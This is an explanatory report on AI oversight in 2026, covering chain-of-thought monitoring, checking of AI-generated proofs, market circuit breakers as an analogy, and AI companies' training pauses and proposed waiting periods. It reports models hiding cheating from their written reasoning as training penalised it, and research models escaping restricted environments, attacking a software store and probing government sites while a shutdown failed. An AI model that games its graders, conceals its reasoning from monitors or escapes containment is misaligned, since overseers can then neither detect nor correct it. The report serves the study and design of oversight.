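Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that, over the course of training, words related to cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions that suggested cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

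If the 26% increase reflects the number of shortcuts, then every 100 at the start became 126 by the end, and the number the model did not mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run by the model's reasoning would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half, when it had probably increased. Such a monitor is worse than none, because the apparent improvement gives people a reason to stop checking for cheating.

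In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, mentions of cheating stayed roughly constant, which suggests that the penalty caused the decline. The run was small and did not contribute to any model Google released, so the same penalty might have a larger or smaller effect elsewhere. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives it as an example of why Google does not penalize what models write in their reasoning.

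Developers can easily train against a model's chain of thought (CoT), its written reasoning, by mistake. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* criticizes Anthropic for doing so more than once. Redwood adds that Anthropic's risk report did not depend much on reading this reasoning, so the mistake mattered less than it would at a company that relied on it. Avoiding this mistake may not be enough. In simple experiments, *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* found that penalizing a model's final answer for admitting to a certain kind of cheating also removed the admission from its reasoning.

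Models may also need to write down less of their reasoning as they improve. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some design changes improved models' ability to solve problems without written reasoning, and that reinforcement learning could increase their control over what they write in it. Neither ability is a perfect measure of how hard a model is to monitor, but OpenAI expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models become more intelligent. Astra, for example, was to use recurrent depth, which lets it do some of its reasoning outside the usual written sequence, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026).

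A company may not know that its model can control its written reasoning. Cheng (2026) observes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro could do this better than any current model, but nobody knew when it came out because the test did not yet exist. OpenAI's detectors of internal activity are therefore a sensible addition, as they don't depend on what a model writes.

### Proofs that computers check before people understand them

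Mathematicians have a much more reliable automatic checker, but it has not solved the problem of understanding. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released hundreds of AI-generated results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to certain hard problems. The proof came with a version for Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof. Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, called the proof's central construction completely new.

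Lean can confirm that a theorem is true if someone has stated it correctly in Lean's language. People still have to work out why the theorem is true and whether the same idea would solve other problems. That takes much longer, and the results are arriving faster than specialists can study them.

For its 2026 meeting, STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, offered authors an optional AI tool that checked their mathematics for rigor. A year later, the conference was more worried about talks by people who couldn't answer basic questions about their own results. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* sets rules for 2027 that limit each author to five submissions, make submissions public under the authors' names, and require a video of an author explaining the work. Authors and reviewers may use AI if they disclose it.

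STOC's *Author Video Instructions* call for a 20 to 30 minute video with a human author visible on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch it, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor. This helps keep out uninformative talks, but the conference may also reject a correct and important proof because its author explains it badly.

STOC's organizers had received about 800 submissions in each of the two previous years and thought 1,200 to 1,600 reasonable for 2027, but the conference's public list showed 1,665 in November, despite the limit. There might have been more without it, though it restricts only how many papers each person can submit. ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, limited authors to 20 papers each, or one if they had never published at a major conference in the field.

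Watching every STOC video once would take 555 to 833 hours, or about six to eight hours for each of the 99 committee members. That is manageable, but a recording is a weak test of understanding because viewers can't ask questions and an author could rehearse an explanation that AI had written. A ten-minute live conversation would be harder to fake, but scheduling 1,665 of them would also be harder. STOC calls its rules experiments, and it will not announce its accepted papers until February 2027.

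### Do AI explanations help people understand?

Experiments from 2025 and 2026 have had mixed results. *Experimental evidence of the effects of large language models versus web search on depth of learning* (Melumad and Yun, 2025) reports seven studies with more than 10,000 participants. People who read an AI summary of a topic reported shallower knowledge than people who followed web links, even when the main facts were the same. They also gave sparser and less original advice on the topic.

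In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software engineers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who could use an AI assistant averaged 50% on a quiz afterward, compared with 67% for those who could not. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that anyone supervising AI agents needs. But participants who asked the assistant to explain things did much better than those who had it do the work for them.

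A carefully designed assistant can improve understanding. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin et al., 2025) compared an AI tutor with a well-taught class for 194 physics students at Harvard. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. The tutor worked from correct solutions that the instructors had supplied, and it led students through problems one step at a time instead of giving them the answers.

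Endsley and Kiris's explanation fits all three results, since people learned less when AI did the thinking for them and more when it made them think. But the students' tutor already had the right answers, whereas nobody has a correct account of an incident while it is still happening. The participants were also studying material that stayed the same while they learned.

People who have half an hour to judge an alert may have to start with a summary. A company could find out what they miss as a result by running drills with recorded incidents. Half the staff would receive the AI investigator's summary and the other half only the agents' records, and both groups would explain what the agents were trying to do. Some of the summaries should be wrong, to test whether staff notice the errors.

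## Does stopping or slowing events give people time to understand them?

An organization can slow events down instead of trying to follow them faster. Stock and futures exchanges do this with circuit breakers, rules that automatically halt trading when prices cross a limit. In 2026, AI companies began halting some of their own work. A halt can interrupt a chain reaction even if nobody understands it, or it can give people time to find out what is happening. Market halts have sometimes interrupted chain reactions within seconds, but they improve understanding only if people can learn something useful before trading resumes.

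### How market halts work

The exchange's computers automatically paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds during the flash crash because a run of stop orders was about to move the price too far at once. Stop orders are instructions to sell once the price falls to a certain level, and one such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next. During the pause, the computers stopped matching buyers with sellers, but traders could still enter and cancel orders. By the end, enough buyers had appeared for the price to start rising. The price might have turned anyway, but the timing suggests that the pause helped, even though nobody could have found the cause of the crash in five seconds.

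Within five weeks of the crash, long before regulators could explain the crash, exchanges introduced a pause for large companies' shares. If a share's price moved 10% in five minutes, trading in it stopped for the next five. A mistaken trade in Washington Post shares triggered the first pause. A committee advising the two market regulators published its recommendations in February 2011, according to the CFTC. In April 2013, exchanges began using price bands, which block such mistaken trades instead of reacting to them.

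Shares in most large companies may not trade more than 5% above or below their average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, trades must stay between $38 and $42. If the price stays at either limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops on every exchange.

| Type of halt | Trigger | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Futures pause (2010) | A run of orders that would move the price too far at once | 5 seconds |
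| Price band for one share | The price stays at the edge of its band for 15 seconds | At least 5 minutes |
| Market-wide breaker | The S&P 500 falls 7%, and again if it falls 13%, below the previous day's close | 15 minutes each (none after 3:25 p.m.) |
| Market-wide breaker | The S&P 500 falls 20% | The rest of the day |
| A firm's kill switch | The firm passes a preset limit, or somebody uses the switch | Until the firm can safely resume |

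Firms also need their own limits. When Knight Capital failed in 2012, an SEC rule already required brokers to check orders against preset limits before sending them to an exchange, but Knight had not connected its limits to the faulty router. The router traded almost 9 million shares a minute, so even a generous limit would have stopped it early. Exchanges have since offered kill switches that cancel all of a firm's waiting orders and block new ones. Staff may hesitate to use one because it can also cancel orders that protect the firm against losses, but an automatic limit takes effect without waiting for them to decide.

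### Three tests of the breakers

On the morning of August 24, 2015, price bands halted trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and funds. Most of the halts involved exchange-traded funds, which hold many shares but can be traded like a single share. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, but they could not calculate that value when some of the holdings had not opened or had been halted. One large fund that tracks the S&P 500 briefly fell more than 20%, while the index fell little more than 5%.

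Some funds reopened at prices that were far too low, and the new bands formed around those prices. As a fund's price recovered, it hit the top of its band and trading stopped again. Exchanges later changed the rules so that a share's main exchange can extend a halt if buy and sell orders are badly out of balance, and the other exchanges have to wait for it to reopen trading.

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A 5% fall in the main index of large companies halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% fall closed the market for the day. On January 4, the first trading day of the year, the index reached both limits. On January 7 it fell 5% in under 15 minutes, and after the pause it reached 7% in about two more minutes. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening, after four trading days.

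The US market-wide breaker stopped trading four times in March 2020, as the COVID-19 pandemic spread:

| Date | When the S&P 500 had fallen 7% | Change by the close |
|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 4 minutes after opening | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 6 minutes after opening | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 1 second after opening | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56 p.m. | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% limit, and trading resumed without the wild prices of 2015. But on three of the four days the market closed lower than it had been when trading stopped. Investors already knew why prices were falling, and they could not learn much about the pandemic in 15 minutes. The halts mainly gave them time to reconsider their orders and find money to cover their losses.

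### Does a nearby halt make people sell faster?

Chinese regulators blamed a "magnet effect" for the failure of their circuit breaker. Suppose the market has fallen 6.5% and trading will stop for the day if the loss reaches 7%. Anyone who needs to sell today has to sell now, and each sale brings the limit closer. Buyers may wait because they do not want to own shares they cannot sell. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) describes a mathematical model in which prices become more volatile as they approach a halt, which makes the halt more likely.

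The US trading halts of October 27, 1997 also fit the argument. Trading stopped for half an hour after the Dow Jones Industrial Average fell 350 points. Less than 25 minutes after trading resumed, the drop reached the next limit, 550 points, which closed the market for the day.

The magnet effect is hard to establish because prices close to a limit are usually already falling fast. A working group of exchanges and trading firms studied the halts of March 2020 and found no significant effect, although the exchanges had an interest in defending a system they ran. Hautsch and Horvath (2019), in *How effective are trading pauses?*, studied pauses in individual shares on Nasdaq and found that traders did behave differently when they expected a pause. The pauses interrupted price trends and helped prices reflect new information, but prices were more volatile afterward.

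The distance between limits may explain much of the difference. In China, a further fall of only 2 percentage points after the first halt closed the market for the day. In 1997 the distance was about 2.6 points, and in 2020 it was 13. A seller who has just lost 7% has little reason to panic about a limit at 20%. Three episodes cannot prove this, especially since 5% falls had been fairly common in China the year before, but they suggest that limits should be far apart and well outside normal movements.

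### What makes a halt useful?

A trigger set in advance saves the time people would otherwise spend agreeing to stop. It also works before anyone understands the problem, if it is based on the right measurement.

A pause gives people time to understand events only if everyone who can keep the activity going slows or stops together. When the New York Stock Exchange slowed trading during the flash crash and other venues did not, orders went to those venues.

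A halt also has to give people a chance to learn something. After trading in a US share is halted, the main exchange collects orders and looks for a price at which it can match the most buyers and sellers. These orders show how many people want to buy, which traders can't tell from a falling price alone. In 15 minutes, people may be able to discover that a trade was a mistake, but they don't have time to reassess an economy.

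Finally, organizations need a test for deciding when to restart. China's market reopened after a fixed 15 minutes, whether or not enough buyers had returned. OpenAI's restart of its hacking tests on July 7 had a similar weakness, because staff had repaired the software store without finding out why the agents had attacked it.

### What AI companies stopped in 2026

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then decided case by case which could resume. On August 7, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, an unreleased model. The company's safety framework therefore required it to slow Astra's development until it had suitable safeguards, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release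 of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explained.

On August 18, OpenAI disclosed that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned run was still on hold. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused any of its development for safety reasons.

OpenAI spent the two weeks attacking its own research systems to find weaknesses, separating them more thoroughly from the internet, and extending its monitoring to more of its work. It also removed shared services that agents might exploit. It moved safety research to the new systems first, so the people studying the problem waited less than everyone else. Meanwhile, staff used smaller training runs to look for bad behavior before risking a large run.

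These safeguards soon failed. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reported that an internal research model escaped from a restricted training environment on September 20. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reported that OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert within 15 minutes, but an automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. Following OpenAI's new 30-minute rule would have stopped the model about two hours sooner. OpenAI detected this escape much faster than the one in July, so most of the remaining delay came after the alert.

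On September 25, OpenAI paused training of its latest models. It said in a statement that it would resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). OpenAI also expected to have to pause again as its models developed. *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the company was again trying to improve the security of its tests.

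By November OpenAI was training models in environments without an internet connection. *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report from 日本時事新聞, describes a system that stops a run automatically if a model reaches the internet, and another that cuts off a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. That would be much faster than two and a half hours, but the 35 seconds start only when somebody gives the order. September's failure also shows that a company needs to test its kill switches regularly, preferably on real training runs and without warning staff.

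OpenAI also shelved a finished model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October, because the model did not meet the company's standards in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). Shelving a model protects the public from it, but the model may still be unsafe inside the company.

### Anthropic's six weeks

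In August, Anthropic said that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehavior that might require a pause like OpenAI's, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic was delaying pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He said that no particular incident had caused the decision and that the company wanted to hold itself to a higher standard.

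Some news reports described a delay in training and others a pause in releases, because Anthropic had done both. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) explained that the company had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the software that detects misuse. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) also reported the pause. Anthropic had also limited employees' use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring. That restriction addresses a danger that remains when a public release is delayed.

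Anthropic planned to use the six weeks to make its models' weights harder to steal and to improve alignment. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the preceding months the company had moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work indefinitely, and that it was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders, from the teams that build its models. These transfers could matter more than the delay because they can continue after January.

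Amodei called a six-week delay "substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), who works at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting research group, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought his model slightly understated the effect. The two claims are compatible because Amodei was describing one model's schedule, while Lifland was estimating the effect on the whole company's progress. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the model it starts training in January may benefit from better methods.

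### How the AI pauses compare with market halts

OpenAI's slowdown on Astra came closest to having a preset trigger, because the company had already decided how it would respond to critical hacking ability. Anthropic chose the date and length of its delay itself, which allowed it to act before an accident. But a company under more financial pressure could as easily choose not to delay.

No company's pause stopped its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed a joint voluntary pause with his staff in September, but that agreement with competitors looked difficult. OpenAI later said its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Amodei hopes that a good example will spread. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices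 attracted them, and he says those companies then take more interest in those practices. This may work for a popular policy that requires little sacrifice, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up several months of progress.

The companies could learn something while they waited. OpenAI could test its defenses by attacking them, much as an exchange can count orders during a trading halt. Finding out whether a model has dangerous intentions is much harder, and six weeks may not be enough. METR needed eleven weeks just to assess how fast Anthropic was advancing.

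The tests for restarting were vague. OpenAI's condition in September was its own confidence, and Anthropic will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. An outsider cannot tell from either condition what evidence would be good enough. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published three days after the September pause, proposes a firmer test, under which a company would have to document its safeguards and its investigations of past incidents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would amount to a safety case, a structured argument from evidence like those used for aircraft and nuclear plants. OpenAI concedes that AI companies cannot yet make such arguments as rigorously as those industries do, but even an imperfect document would give an embedded evaluator specific claims to dispute.

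### A waiting period for new models

In June 2026, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing AI development. The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI* described the company's main concern as recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI argued that democratic governments, not companies acting alone, must ultimately set the rules.

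By November 30, Amodei had a more specific proposal for Congress. A company that develops a frontier model with significantly greater capabilities would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve the capabilities of future models. A qualified agency could lengthen the wait. Amodei wants to prevent a model from building its successor, which then builds another, without people understanding what is happening. He does not want to prohibit companies from using AI to write code, which they have done for years.

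The three-month wait would keep a company from using its best model for capabilities research during that time. If the length of task that models can finish doubles every four months, a three-month-old model can finish tasks about 60% as long as the newest one can. With the 14-day wait in Anthropic's voluntary trial, the figure would be about 92%. The shorter wait would slow research much less, but it could reveal practical problems, such as how to stop employees from using the new model out of habit.

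Lifland estimated the effects on two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Length of wait | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of very uncertain forecasts. They also assume that companies apply the wait to every small improvement and, for the longer wait, that they start in January 2027. If the law covered only "significantly greater" capabilities, a company could release many modest updates, each below the limit. Regulators would therefore need to measure the total improvement since the last model that completed its wait.

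Amodei also suggested two broader ways to slow development. The government could limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research, or it could block the training or use of models that reach certain capabilities without matching safeguards. Johnson reported that Amodei prefers blocking models because it rewards companies for making them safer. The AI Futures Project prefers limiting computing power. It expects disputes over any decision to block a model, since nobody can yet measure the risk well.

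METR's review of Anthropic's risk report supports that concern. METR found the conclusion plausible but the evidence weak, and a regulator would have had to decide whether that was enough. Limits on computing power would be easier to check, but they would slow careful and careless companies alike.

### OpenAI's shared limits

On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. All frontier companies would agree to the limits, which could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each limit.

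OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of the pretraining loss. A perplexity of 5 means that a model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among five equally likely ones. Perplexity is hard to dispute, but like pretraining loss, it does not capture the effects of later training. OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do, and perplexity does not measure that directly.

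Shared limits would stop companies from overtaking one that paused. But Constantin (2026) observed in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI did not propose a figure for the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or say what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Without those details, the proposal has no working trigger for a pause and no test for restarting.

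A visible limit might also create a magnet effect. If companies know when a restriction begins, they have a reason to finish training their most powerful models before then. That incentive would be weaker if the restriction covered the use of existing models as well as new training.

### Would the rules favor big companies?

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect established companies from competitors. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *AI leaders beg*, quote his argument that large companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance, especially if they sell a single family of models, while businesses that make many small custom models would have to pay similar costs repeatedly.

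He has a point about audits and evaluators, since no start-up could match what Anthropic and Accenture expect to spend on embedded evaluation. But a waiting period that covers only frontier models would not affect most small firms and would mainly burden the companies with the most capable models. Lawmakers could keep it that way by exempting custom models that add no dangerous abilities. They could not safely exempt every small model, since some have few guardrails and anyone can download and modify them.

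Amodei's position on other laws also fits poorly with an attempt at capture. In passages quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, he wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules in most areas and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. A company seeking only to protect itself would probably ask for the opposite.

ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Investors may have thought regulation would help the company, or they may have been reacting to something else. The rise at least suggests they did not expect a six-week delay to do serious damage.

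### Months, years and competition with China

The AI Futures Project objects that Amodei's measures are far too small. Lifland argues that making the risk very low would take many years of slower development, and that the United States is nowhere near that far ahead of China. The project therefore wants American companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that they are serious, while the government tries to negotiate an international slowdown. If China refused, the companies would resume only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

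Amodei thinks a complete pause is infeasible and undesirable. He does not want authoritarian states to build advanced AI first, he expects great benefits from the technology, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz doubts that moderate caution and good management will be enough for systems much more capable than today's.

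President Trump opposes any slowdown. He said in September that the United States would not be "putting on brakes", because it was leading China "by a lot" and he intended to keep it that way. Amodei replies that this lead allows the country to take reasonable precautions, and that it has other ways to hold China back, such as restricting exports of advanced chips.

Amodei estimates that American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a 60 to 90 day wait postponed the later of Lifland's milestones by 3.5 to 5 months and Chinese companies did not slow down, it would use up about 30% to 80% of that lead. So the United States could probably stay ahead after one such wait, but not after the years of waiting that the AI Futures Project thinks necessary. Chinese companies might also slow down if they learn from American models, and the United States would then lose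 less of its lead.

An agreement with China would remove much of this drawback, but each government would need a way to check that the other's companies had stopped. Large data centers are visible from the air, but it is much harder to tell whether the computers inside are training a new model, running an old one for customers or helping to design the next one.
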